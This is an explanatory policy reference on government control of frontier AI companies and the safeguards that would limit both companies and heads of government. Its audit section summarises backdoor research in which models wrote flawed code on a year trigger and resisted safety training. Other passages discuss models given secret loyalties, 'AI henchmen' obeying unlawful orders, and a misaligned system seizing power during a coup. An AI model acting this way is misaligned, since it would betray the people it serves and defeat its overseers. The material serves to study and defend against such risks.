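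Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a milder form of ownership. According to *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, he would make the largest AI companies pay a one-time 50 per cent tax in shares, which a public fund would hold. The government would get votes, board seats and the power to block decisions it thought bad for citizens. The tax is far larger than the 5 per cent that OpenAI offered. Reason objects that drawing on humanity's books and code does not make a company public property. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, Schneier and Sanders (no relation to the senator) share the senator's fear of concentrated power but reject his remedy. The government could use its blocking power to stop a dangerous release, but a president could also use it to extract favours.

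Adam Thierer opposes both outright government ownership and partial stakes. In his article for the R Street Institute, he argues that officials who own part of an industry end up choosing its winners, and that companies then compete for political favour. He cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set American air fares and routes and protected established airlines so thoroughly that the economist in charge of it, Alfred Kahn, helped abolish it. The Trump administration used its special share in US Steel to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open, and Thierer expects officials with similar influence over an AI company to press it to change its models' output, which he fears would threaten free speech.

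His examples are good evidence of how governments use such powers. But he assumes that competition will continue if the government stays out, and a company a year ahead might already have ended it. He also accepts generally applicable regulation as a better answer, although a president can abuse his power over a company without owning it. One of his own examples is the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, a regulator who threatened broadcasters' licences over coverage he disliked.

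In *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, Herd (2025) is unsure whether government control would help or harm. He argues in its favour that fewer projects mean fewer chances of disaster. If four independent projects each had a 3 per cent chance of losing control of their AI, the chance that at least one would fail would be 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for a single project. But he also warns that a few people could gain permanent power and that a race between companies could become a more hostile race between states. He expects governments to take control informally, with a couple of officials visiting each company and asking to follow its progress.

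By this calculation, merging is safer only if the merged project is as careful as each separate one. If secrecy and haste raised the merged project's chance of failure from 3 to 12 per cent, merging would be slightly riskier. Herd's uncertainty about government control in general is reasonable, but officials choose between particular designs and can rule some out. A secret project with no outside inspection would have most of the dangers he lists and would still tempt other states to race.

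### A partnership with allies

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposed a five-phase plan for the United States to share a frontier AI project with its democratic allies and the leading companies. The allies would include Britain, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The companies would include the chip designer Nvidia, the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC, OpenAI and Anthropic.

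1. The governments agree on a pilot project, its funding and its site, and order the next generation of chips in advance.
2. The project builds a computing cluster and trains one frontier model, with tests before, during and after training. Members get access to the model, or licensed bodies in each country receive its weights.
3. If the pilot succeeds, the members pay for a larger cluster and a better model, then decide again, roughly every one or two years.
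4. The remaining private and national projects join. Nobody bans private frontier training, but chip makers sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps only to it.
5. The partnership makes agreements with adversaries such as China, showing them enough of its work to prove that it has no secret training run.

Belfield ranked this allied project against a private project and a purely national one. He put the allied project first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. He put the national project first for security but last for resistance to misuse, below even the private project. He thinks an allied project would be harder to misuse because governments would have to share evidence and persuade each other before acting.

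Belfield admits that his fourth phase would concentrate power further, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". He adds that rising costs already restrict frontier training to a few giant companies, and that the project would need strong oversight from Congress and the courts. The cost argument has weakened since 2024. He expected a training site in 2030 to need 5 gigawatts, which he thought would strain even the largest companies, but OpenAI's Stargate programme already aims for twice that.

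The allies would also have less control than the name suggests. Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions after notifying or consulting its partners, and he would put the computers in the United States under American guard. The partners' main protection would be their right to leave. Their leaving would hurt a president who still needed Dutch chip-making machines or Taiwanese chips for the next model, but it would do little to stop him from using the model he already had. Belfield also allows the option of giving each ally a copy of the weights, which would make the threat to leave more credible because an ally could then go on without the Americans.

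### What CERN and Intelsat governed

People often call this kind of project a "CERN for AI". Twelve European governments founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954, after particle accelerators had become too expensive for universities and then for small countries. Each member has one vote on which machines to build and how to pay for them. CERN built its accelerators one after another, so its members never had to commit to the whole programme at once. Belfield copies this approach in his third phase.

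CERN's founding convention forbids military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. Neither rule would suit a frontier AI project. CERN can publish its findings without arming anyone, but an AI laboratory that published its weights would give everyone the model. Belfield therefore prefers the comparison with the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with several allies in three tiers, according to what each contributed. That programme was notorious for delays and extra costs. The leading partner in such a project can also expel others, as Washington did in 2019 when it removed Turkey for buying Russian air defences, even though Turkish factories made parts for the aircraft.

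Intelsat is a closer precedent for sharing a technology in which one country leads. The United States and a group of mostly Western countries founded it in 1964 to own and run the satellites that carried telephone calls and television between continents. Members voted in proportion to their investment. Comsat, a private company that Congress had created to represent the United States, began with 61 per cent of the votes, but important decisions also needed the support of other members with at least 12.5 per cent. The United States could therefore block these decisions but not make them alone. From 1973 a permanent agreement capped any member's vote at 40 per cent.

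A joint AI laboratory could adopt the same voting rule, which would prevent any president from approving a new use of the model without foreign consent. The rule was easier to keep for satellites, because a member that defied the others could not secretly copy one, and a satellite could not help its owner seize power. The United States also had power over its partners beyond its votes, because they depended on American rockets. In the 1970s it agreed to launch Symphonie, a French and German satellite, only if its owners did not use it commercially, and European governments went on to build their own rocket, Ariane. Belfield thinks allies shut out of an American AI project might likewise build their own, though he considers that a poor second choice for them.

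### What forecasters expected, and what happened in 2026

*The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* describes the most systematic attempt to predict that role, a workshop that Anderson-Samways and Delaney ran for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy met online for three hours. The experts had worked for the Pentagon, the CIA, a national laboratory, an intelligence research agency and the public-sector arms of two large AI companies.

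The organisers asked participants to imagine that, by the end of 2035, someone in the United States had built an AI system that speeds up research on AI methods tenfold. They then asked for the chance that a government-led project had built and acquired it. A project counted only if the government decided when training started and stopped, and received the finished model to use as it saw fit.

The average answer was 34 per cent overall, 28 per cent among the forecasters and 40 per cent among the experts. The participants divided the 34 per cent among five forms of project.

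| Form of government-led project | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Consortium of several laboratories | 14% |
| One private contractor | 9% |
| Government laboratory from the start | 4% |
| Company nationalised during the project | 4% |
| Company compelled by law | 3% |

If the government led the project, they gave a 46 per cent chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control it. Multiplying the two averages gives a chance of about 16 per cent that the first system of this kind would be under military or intelligence control.

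The participants were very unsure. Their ranges for the main question averaged 11 to 61 per cent, and discussion barely changed their minds. The organisers also showed them 35 past American innovations. The government had led 78 per cent of the very expensive projects on the list but only 23 per cent of the notable AI systems, so the answer depends heavily on which of these groups advanced AI resembles. The group had only eleven people, and there is little evidence on how well such methods predict events a decade away.

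Nothing the US government did in 2026 met the workshop's definition. The Pentagon bought finished models, and officials restricted Fable 5 after Anthropic had trained it. No agency decided when a frontier training run began or ended, and nobody merged the companies. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, which is also well short of a tenfold speed-up.

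But some of the participants' reasons look weaker after that year. Three thought the political climate ruled out legal compulsion, and five thought a foreign adversary's progress might make it more likely. In February the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic over contract terms, although no foreign breakthrough had prompted it. Four participants expected the government to prefer a supporting role, partly because of its faith in markets, but Thierer counts a dozen companies in which the Trump administration took stakes or golden shares within a year. Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, warned in March that an industry that took white-collar jobs and snubbed the military would provoke its own nationalisation, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

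Three participants thought the government was more likely to acquire a powerful model after a company had finished it. The workshop's question excluded that case, so the 34 per cent does not include it. Yet it fits 2026 best, since the Pentagon bought finished models. The omission matters a great deal to anyone worried about a future president, because a president can give a finished model the same orders as one trained under government supervision.

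## Safeguards that limit both the company and the head of government

Most safeguards restrain either the company or the state. A model trained to refuse unlawful orders from anyone could restrain both, because a president who obtains a finished model also obtains whatever refusals its developer trained into it.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) argues that AI agents, defined as systems that do computer tasks as well as a human expert, should serve their users only within the law. The paper calls an agent an "AI henchman" if it breaks the law whenever that serves its user and the risk is low enough. In one scenario, set in 2032, a president in a tough re-election race secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate her opponent. Human officers might refuse out of conscience or fear of prison, but AI henchmen would have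 neither reason to refuse.

Lawsuits would not fill the gap. If a prison warden withholds a prisoner's medicine until he loses his sight, the prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI system running the prison did the same, he might have nobody to sue, because the civil rights law allows suits only against a "person" and the state may be immune. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) reports that few of the more than forty scholars who discussed the proposal in Cambridge in August 2025 disputed that liability would deter government AI less than it deters officials.

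O'Keefe and colleagues rely on the ability of current models to read statutes and judgments in ordinary language, whereas older proposals would have translated a few legal rules into computer code. Suppose the White House told a tax agency's model to audit 400 named donors to the opposition. The model would search for the relevant law, find the 1998 act that forbids the president to request such audits, and refuse. If the law were unclear, the model could consult a human lawyer before deciding.

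The model would not have to enforce every rule. *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier post by O'Keefe, limits the idea to a defined set of laws, and the later article gives priority to the Constitution, the core of criminal law and basic duties not to harm others. Complete obedience would also cause problems. According to Lawfare, people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules.

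Models are getting better at law. GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, and OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. But exam questions supply the facts, so these grades don't show how well a model would apply the law if a leader lied to it to get its help.

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want governments to require proof that AI agents obey the law, even when told not to, before giving them government power. An agency could deploy only models that scored high enough in a test. But a model that passed might still obey some unlawful orders. If a model refuses all of 3,000 unlawful test orders, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that it would obey fewer than about one in 1,000 orders of that kind. At a rate of exactly one in 1,000, a leader who tried 1,000 times would still have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least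 once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A government would therefore also need to require that every refusal be reported immediately to an inspector outside the leader's control, so that the first refused order alerts the inspector.

A model that refuses illegal orders would restrain a chief executive, a project director and a president alike, as long as none of them could change the model. But anyone who holds the weights may be able to train it to stop refusing. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest letting courts cancel decisions made by AI henchmen, and building chips that run only certified agents. They also acknowledge that current training methods cannot guarantee that a model will obey any set of rules, so it might break the law even if everyone involved wanted it to comply.

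No American statute requires government AI to refuse unlawful orders. Developers have voluntarily adopted partial safeguards. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave. It says Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. But the constitution covers the company's general models and allows for specialised ones that do not fully fit it. A ministry is more likely than most customers to use a specialised model.

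### Who decides what is lawful

A law-following model needs a way to settle disputed legal questions, and each method has a weakness. If the model relies on its own reading of the law, it may act on conclusions that no judge would accept, in thousands of offices at once. It could instead predict what a court would decide. O'Keefe and colleagues find this more appealing, provided the model ignores the chance of bribing a judge or obtaining a pardon. But many rules that bind the executive branch never come before a court, so there may be no ruling to predict.

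The president's own lawyers could also decide what the law means. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issues interpretations that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could constitutionally require AI to disregard them. A model that always deferred to the office would offer little protection. In August 2002, for example, the office advised that the CIA could lawfully waterboard a prisoner. The department withdrew its main opinion on torture two years later.

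When courts are slow, the model's default should depend on whether a mistake can be undone. It could follow the government's lawyers in a dispute over a grant, because a court can order repayment later. It should not help detain a legislator or delete voter records until a judge has ruled. If the president orders officials to ignore a judgment, the law is clear and the model should follow the judgment.

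A harder case is a crisis in which two institutions both claim authority. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that O'Keefe and colleagues cite, suggests that military AI could leave such a crisis to human soldiers. That is sensible while human soldiers can still settle the matter. Once they no longer can, it could help a plotter, because, as Davidson pointed out, a coup might succeed with a tenth of the robots if the rest did nothing.

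Giving judges the last word would also concentrate power, because a single district judge's ruling could immediately change the behaviour of every government AI system. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to a panel of district judges drawn at random from across the country.

### When the law itself changes

A model that follows the law will also follow new laws, so it offers little protection against an elected leader who changes the law step by step. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. The vote looked legal, although the police had arrested many opposition deputies and armed Nazis surrounded the chamber. A model would have had to decide whether the act was valid, and one that looked only at the published text would have obeyed it.

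Congress could require a waiting period before government AI acts on any new law that weakens elections, courts or the rights of the opposition, so that judges could review the law first. It could also require several institutions to approve changes to the model's instructions. These steps could make such changes slower and more visible, but they would not stop a leader who controlled the legislature and the courts for years.

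Some harmful uses of AI are legal. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that an action may be harmless when people do it but damaging when AI does it at superhuman speed or on a huge scale. Analyzing purchased data about Americans, which Amodei worried about, is an example. A law-following model would do this analysis until Congress banned it.

### Whether refusal puts the developer above the government

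A model that can refuse a president seems to put the company that trained it above the elected government, because the company chooses the training examples and voters cannot remove its engineers. The Pentagon made a similar complaint about Anthropic's two limits.

Under the proposal for law-following AI, the limits come from the law, which elected legislators make and courts interpret. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to a company's own ethics for this reason, and cite the dispute over Google's Gemini, which in 2024 produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943 and left many people worried that developers were building their politics into their models. Soldiers must already disobey clearly unlawful orders, and this does not put their instructors above the president. Katalina Hernandez Delgado's *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the proposal builds on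 the ordinary law of agency, under which a person who acts for someone else keeps an independent duty to obey the law.

The proposal is also compatible with the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses", because a law-following model would not refuse any lawful use. The dispute would then be about who decides which uses are lawful.

This reply works well for clear violations, such as killing a political opponent. It is weaker where lawyers disagree, because a developer could present its own preferences as law. To prevent that, the developer would have to publish the rules it trains the model on, and a body independent of both the company and the president would have to test the model. Courts would also need the power to correct it. Congress would have to protect the developer too, because a defense secretary might use the D.C. Circuit's broad reading of "manipulate" against a company whose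 model had refused him.

### Selling any model the company uses

Ajeya Cotra, who described how a leading company could gain power over the state, proposes two legal duties for AI companies. They would have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that make it hard for a chief executive to secretly train them to do otherwise. They would also have to offer for sale any model they use internally. She wants a third party to verify compliance with both duties.

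The duty to sell would prevent a company from keeping a far better model to itself. Security researchers could look for the model's flaws, rivals could study it, and the armed forces could use it to prepare defenses against it. The duty mainly restrains the company, but it also limits a president indirectly, because Congress, state governments and newspapers could buy the same model.

A rule requiring the company to sell everyone access to its models would fail if the company set a prohibitive price or sold very little computing time. Even at a fair price, a customer that could afford 100 copies would not match a company running 100,000. The larger problem is that some models are dangerous to sell. If Anthropic had been required to sell Mythos to everyone in April 2026, attackers would have got it at the same time as the banks and software makers that needed to repair their systems. A safer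 rule would give vetted buyers access first and have a regulator, rather than the company, decide who qualifies.

No country has such a rule, and the leading developers still use new models internally before releasing them.

### Audits for secret loyalties

Forethought recommends that outside experts examine models for secret loyalties before governments or armies adopt them. The experts would question the model, study its internal workings and search its training data for signs that someone had taught it to favour a particular person. This would restrain a chief executive or project director who acted in secret, but not a president who openly ordered AI to put his instructions first.

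The best-known test of such audits is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published in March 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could only talk to the model and had no access to its weights or training data, did not. If a company lets auditors use only the finished product, they may therefore miss problems that auditors with more access would find.

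In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Anthropic researchers later found that a simple measurement of the models' internal activity could detect when they were about to misbehave, but warned that the method might not work on a model that had developed such behaviour naturally.

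In all these experiments the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, so they knew there was something to find. The evidence supports using audits to catch crude or careless attempts to give a model a secret loyalty, but not to certify that a model has none, least of all when the model is much more capable than the auditor's tools.

Since Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic has checked its new models for hidden goals before releasing them. No American law requires an independent audit for secret loyalties. Companies will hire auditors under the White House accord, but those auditors are to monitor safety in general.

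### Several suppliers and several users

Forethought also advises governments to buy AI from several companies. If five suppliers each provided the software for a fifth of an army's drones, a secret loyalty in one company's model would affect only that fifth, and the other models could monitor it for strange behaviour. This protects the state from a company, but because a president would command the drones from all five suppliers, it protects citizens from him only if the models refuse unlawful orders.

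The Pentagon already buys from several developers, and in July 2025 it signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. But using several suppliers is weakest as a safeguard when one company has a year's lead, because the government would then have to choose between relying on that company and giving part of its forces much worse software.

Even if the government buys AI from several suppliers, the institutions that check the president need good AI of their own. Forethought therefore wants Congress, the courts and other oversight bodies to have access to the same capabilities as the executive. If a department's AI produced 50,000 pages of legal argument in a day, a court could use its own model to check every citation by the next morning. Congress's auditors could use AI to search a department's spending records for an undisclosed project.

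The executive could undermine independent access to advanced AI for Congress and the courts by classifying the best model or by running the computers that Congress uses, which might let officials read legislators' questions. Congress and the courts would need separate contracts, budgets and computers. So far they have only ordinary products. The House of Representatives announced in 2025 that it would give thousands of its staff access to Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which is useful for office work but does not match a model that a leading company or a classified project has not released.

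### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside examiner who works inside a developer with access to its unreleased models. Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to admit such evaluators permanently, and Altman then promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators could learn of a new model when it finished training, see who was using it, and notice if the chief executive had asked for unmonitored access.

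Evaluators restrain the company by revealing what it does, but they cannot stop it. Their value depends on whom they can report to. An evaluator who can report only to the company's managers adds little, and one who reports only to the White House gives the president information that Congress lacks. A contract or law should let evaluators report serious dangers to congressional committee members of both parties at the same time as to the executive branch.

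METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 are the best example so far of outside evaluation at an AI developer. But Anthropic kept much of the evidence out of the public version of the report, and METR's assignment was to measure the pace of research, not to look for abuses of power. Companies' pledges to give evaluators access are voluntary, so a company could withdraw access when it mattered most. In a government project, officials could do the same by cancelling an evaluator's security clearance.

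### Approval by several people

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sets out how to make a single US government AI project safer, without taking a position on whether the government should merge AI development into one. Its central proposal is a civilian board of technical experts with binding powers from Congress. The project would need the board's approval, by more than a simple majority, before starting a large training run, moving on to the later stages of training, using the model inside the project, or giving it access to further systems or data. At each step, the technical staff would have to show that going ahead was safe.

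Stopping a training run would be much easier than starting one. Any member of the technical staff could halt a run at once, as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line by pulling a cord. Longer halts would need approval from more senior people. The president could also order a halt, but the board would decide whether to resume.

Hastings-Woodhouse models the appointments on those to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons plants. The president nominates the board's five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. If one five-year term ended each year and decisions needed four votes, a new president would normally have to wait until the fourth year to appoint enough members to win a vote. Dismissing members would let the president appoint enough sooner. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher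 Hanson, a member of the similar Nuclear Regulatory Commission, before Hanson's term ended.

The proposed board would also leave much of the danger from a president unaddressed. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board to technical safety as far as possible, leaves decisions about how to use the model to others, and treats the concentration of power as outside her subject. The board could block an unsafe training run but would have no clear authority over an order to spy on senators. Congress could fill part of this gap by telling the board to consider civil liberties as well as safety when it votes on giving the model access to more data, such as tax or phone records.

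*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by Gladstone AI, a company that has advised the US government on AI security, says the formal chain of command may differ from the real one. A president's order would reach the model through a director, operators and engineers, and any of them might be able to change what the model was told or how it had learned to respond. Nuclear forces use a two-person rule so that no single officer can launch a weapon, but the president can order a launch without anyone's consent. An AI project that copied this rule would protect the president from a disloyal director, but it would not stop the president from misusing the model against citizens.

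Limiting the head of government would require consent from outside the executive branch for some uses of AI. A judge might have to approve any search of Americans' data and any use of AI to direct the use of force inside the country. The United States has tried something similar since 1978, when Congress created a special court to approve wiretaps of suspected foreign agents. The court works in secret and usually hears only the government's side. From 2006 it allowed the National Security Agency to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. The public learned of this from a leak in 2013, and in 2015 an ordinary appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised it. A court that approves uses of AI should therefore hear from an opposing lawyer and publish its interpretations of the law.

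### Protection for people who speak up

Most of these safeguards depend on an insider to report that something is wrong. Hastings-Woodhouse would adapt the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure for staff who disagree with a safety decision. A panel of three, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, would review the complaint. The employee could stay anonymous by speaking through a representative, and could appeal the panel's decision.

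A dissent procedure for staff can restrain a company's managers or a project's director. It does less to restrain a president if every report goes to presidential appointees, so staff also need a protected route to Congress. Existing law has gaps. The federal office that handles whistleblower cases has said it is "untested" whether the law protects federal employees who use dissent procedures. Contractors are generally protected only if they report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove when experts disagree about the risks of AI. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

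She also proposes a special inspector general with technical expertise. Inspectors general can demand documents and must report to Congress, but they too depend on the president's restraint. Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them on one night in January 2025 without giving Congress the thirty days' notice the law required.

California has gone further than the federal government in protecting whistleblowers at private AI companies. Since January 2026, its SB 53 has covered employees who assess catastrophic risks at large AI developers. Even a perfect whistleblower law would lose its effect as AI replaced staff, because there would be fewer employees to protect. A model that reported unlawful orders could partly take their place.

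### Company trusts

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to keep the company from serving only its investors. When Anthropic described it in 2023, the trust had five trustees with no financial stake in the company and a special class of shares that would eventually let them elect a majority of the directors. The directors can dismiss the chief executive, so the trustees could indirectly remove one who misused a model.

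The trust restrains the chief executive and the shareholders but has no power over the government. A president who obtained a copy of the weights could ignore the trust. It may also restrain the company less than it appears to. Under the published design, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. The trustees also have to learn of an abuse in time to act, and they choose directors rather than supervise the use of models. OpenAI's board had similar formal power when it fired Sam Altman in November 2023, but it could not prevent his return.

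Trustees would be more useful if embedded evaluators reported to them directly and if no one could change the trust's rules while the company held a large lead. Neither measure would replace public law, because trustees are not accountable to voters.

### Conditions on taking control

A law that allows the government to take control of an AI model can also limit the scope and duration of that power. Congress could pass such a law before any company is a year ahead of its competitors, while nobody knows which company or president it will affect.

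1. A defined trigger. An independent body would have to find that a company had both a long lead and a model with specified dangerous abilities, such as breaking into well-defended government systems. Because a few months can matter more than a year if research speeds up, the required lead should shorten as the pace rises. A president's own statement that there is an emergency should not be enough.
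2. A vote of Congress. In an emergency the president might secure the weights or stop the model for thirty days. He should not be able to give the model orders until both houses had voted to allow it.
3. An expiry date. The powers should end after a year, and in any case before the next inauguration, unless Congress votes to renew them. A rule that let them continue until Congress objected would be much weaker, because the president could veto the objection.
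4. A plan for return. The law should say who gets the chips, staff and contracts back. It should also keep the number of copies of the weights small from the start, because nobody could later prove that officials had deleted them all.

These conditions would restrain the company too, since it would know in advance what would trigger government intervention. But it might hide its progress to avoid intervention, so the law would work only if inspectors had access to unreleased models.

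Expiry dates often fail because legislators renew powers out of habit or fear. The Patriot Act of 2001 set an end date for sixteen surveillance powers, but Congress made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. Congress can also hold to a deadline, as the return of the railways in 1920 shows. No existing American law contains all four conditions for AI. Most powers under the Defense Production Act have expiry dates, but their expiry would not make the government give up a copy of a model it had already obtained.

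## Which arrangement is safer in which scenario

An official deciding whether to leave a leading model with its company or put it under state control is weighing the risk that the company might abuse its lead against the risk that a head of government might abuse the model. Some of each risk remains under either choice, because a company may keep some of its power after a takeover and a president can pressure a company the state does not own.

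### A rule for comparing the two risks

The following rule is this reference's own illustration, and all the numbers in it are made-up examples. It uses four quantities.

- f is the chance that the company abuses its lead if the government leaves it alone.
- r is the share of that risk that remains after a takeover.
- g is the chance that a leader abuses AI under state control.
- d is the share of that risk that exists even without a takeover, because the state can coerce the company.

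Leaving the company alone carries a total risk of about f + dg. A takeover carries a total risk of about rf + g. The takeover is therefore safer when

f(1 − r) > g(1 − d).

The left side is the company risk that a takeover removes, and the right side is the leader risk that it adds.

Suppose f is 4 per cent, r is 0.5, g is 3 per cent and d is 0.4. A takeover removes 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 percentage points of company risk and adds 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 points of leader risk. The takeover is slightly safer, with a total risk of 5.0 per cent instead of 5.2. If g is 6 per cent, the takeover adds 3.6 points of leader risk and is clearly worse.

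The rule works only for small chances, because adding two chances double-counts the cases where both abuses happen. The error is tiny in the first example, where the exact totals are 4.94 and 5.15 per cent and the takeover is still slightly safer.

The answer in that example changes once g passes 3.3 per cent. Nobody can estimate the chance of a future president's misconduct that precisely, so the rule cannot settle close cases. It is more useful for showing officials which facts to look for.

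One such fact is how much the company would lose in the takeover. If the government only copied the weights, the company would keep its model, computers and staff, and r might be 0.9. The takeover would then remove only 0.4 points of company risk while still adding 1.8 points of leader risk. To lower r, the government would have to take away the company's ability to run the model for its own purposes. Even then, some of the risk would remain if the company's chief executive became director of the state project.

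### What a president can do without a takeover

The events of 2026 give mixed evidence about d. Anthropic survived its punishment for refusing the Pentagon, so a rich company can hold out against a president. According to the New York Times opinion article *The AI laden future we feared is already here*, the talks collapsed over a clause barring the Pentagon from using Claude to analyse bulk commercial data. A leader who wanted to monitor his opponents would need much the same analysis. But Anthropic's refusal covered only its own model, and the Pentagon soon had another supplier, OpenAI, though OpenAI later won a similar limit on surveillance. As long as several companies have similar models, d depends on the most compliant of them, but if one company were a year ahead, d would depend mainly on that company.

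*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on cybersecurity and national AI capability, treats frontier AI as a strategic asset that a government controls when the developers are in its territory. Among other means, it considers export controls, which raise d only if the government can offer to lift them in return for the company's cooperation.

Companies may also give in before anyone threatens them. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) argues that technology executives do what Donald Trump wants to protect their business, and mentions Google's use of the name "Gulf of America". It adds that being close to him could look bad once the new Democratic majorities start investigating the companies. Changing a name on a map is a much smaller concession than helping to spy on voters, so this is weak evidence that d is high, but it does suggest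 that d changes with elections.

A crisis would probably raise d as well. Herd, who says he is not a legal expert, writes in *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* that legal systems look solid in peacetime but governments seem to do what they want in a perceived crisis.

### Several leaders and one set of powers

If each of three successive leaders has a 3 per cent chance of abusing the model, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97³, or about 8.7 per cent. With d still at 0.4, a takeover that lasted through all three would add 5.2 percentage points of leader risk, compared with 1.8 for one leader. An expiry date that actually ended the powers after the first leader would avoid 3.4 of those points, which is more than the 2.0 points of company risk that the takeover removes.

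The company risk could grow over the same period. A chief executive has no fixed term, and a company that turned a one-year lead into lasting dominance would remain dangerous for as long as it stayed dominant. In this example, f would have to reach about 10.5 per cent over the three leaders' terms for the longer takeover to be safer.

The 8.7 per cent figure assumes that the three chances are independent. If the same political conditions would produce either three abusive leaders or none, the combined chance would be only 3 per cent. But an early leader who weakened the courts would make abuse by later ones more likely.

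*Liberty by Design* avoids the need for such estimates. It recommends assuming that voters will one day elect a would-be tyrant, and designing institutions that would survive his rule. An official who followed this advice would ask how much such a president could do with the model before anyone stopped him. The official would reject a state project that let such a president destroy those institutions, even if g were small.

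### Severity, recovery and loss of control

The rule treats every abuse as equally bad. A company might use its lead to overcharge customers or to overthrow the government, so f should count only abuses as grave as those counted in g. Even then, a leader's abuse may do more or less harm than a company's. In the first example, a government takeover stops being the safer choice if the leader's abuse would do 12 per cent more harm than the company's. That could easily be the case, because a president already commands an army and a police force, which a company would first have to acquire or subvert.

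Abuses also differ in how long they last. Voters have removed several elected leaders who were dismantling the checks on their power, and courts have broken up monopolies. If AI replaced the soldiers and officials who might refuse orders, either kind of abuse could become permanent. A permanent loss deserves far more weight than an equally likely temporary one.

The AI might also escape human control, whoever owned it. A government takeover could reduce that danger by ending a race between companies, or increase it by starting a race between states. In the first example, the takeover is better by only 0.2 percentage points. If it also raised the chance of losing control of the AI from 5 to 6 per cent, the added risk would be five times as large as that benefit.

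These risks can affect one another. A chief executive and a president might plot together, in which case neither private nor public ownership would protect anyone. A plotter would also have to let AI do work he could not check, because most people able to check it would oppose him. An attempted coup could therefore give a misaligned system (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) an opportunity to take power itself.

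The rule also compares only two choices, and a third may be better than both. Suppose a licensing regulator with inspectors inside the company cut the company risk from 4 to 2.4 per cent, but the power to withhold licences gave the president more influence and raised the leader risk from 1.2 to 1.5 per cent. The total would be 3.9 per cent, compared with 5.2 per cent if the government did nothing and 5.0 per cent after a takeover.

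### A year's lead with working courts and legislature

As long as the courts and Congress can still restrain the president, the company should keep control of its model, overseen by a licensing regulator. Evaluators embedded in the company should report to Congress as well as to the executive, and the company should have to sell access to models nearly as capable as its best. This arrangement removes much of the risk from the company without giving any president the power to command the model.

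The best argument for a government takeover at this point is that it is safest while the courts and legislature still work. They could set strict terms for a state project and enforce them, which they might be unable to do a few years later. If the government regulated the company instead, the regulator would have to judge the company's model with weaker AI and might not notice that it was being deceived.

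But a state project might not keep to its terms. Forethought says it has seen no plan that seems nearly robust enough to stop a merged project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had huge amounts of power. A company could also defy its regulator, but the federal police and the army would be outside the company and could act against it. A president who misused a state project would also command the police and the army.

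The regulator should also test for abuses of power before it grants a licence. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) attacks Anthropic for wanting regulators to block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Whether or not that is a fair account of the company's position, a threshold based on casualties would miss most abuses of power. A company could rig an election or build a secret loyalty into a model without physically hurting anyone.

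If inspectors found that the company had hidden a model from them, or had hidden what it was doing with one, licensing would have failed, and a temporary takeover, approved by Congress and with an expiry date, would be safer. A takeover could also be justified if the company's research sped up tenfold and the regulator needed months to assess each model. In that case, halting the research until the regulator caught up might be better than a takeover, if the government could enforce a halt.

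### A year's lead with a leader who ignores the courts

If the president defies final court judgments and spends money that Congress has refused him, the model is safer outside the government. Congress should also avoid creating new powers over the company that he could use to coerce it. Suppose such a president has a 20 per cent chance of abusing a state-controlled model, and a takeover would remove 2.0 percentage points of company risk. The takeover would be safer only if d were above 0.9, meaning he could already do more than nine tenths of the harm without the takeover.

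Selling the model to Congress, the courts and other possible opponents of the president would reduce the danger further. They would still have less capable AI than a government with the full model, because the company would have to withhold abilities such as advanced hacking from most of them.

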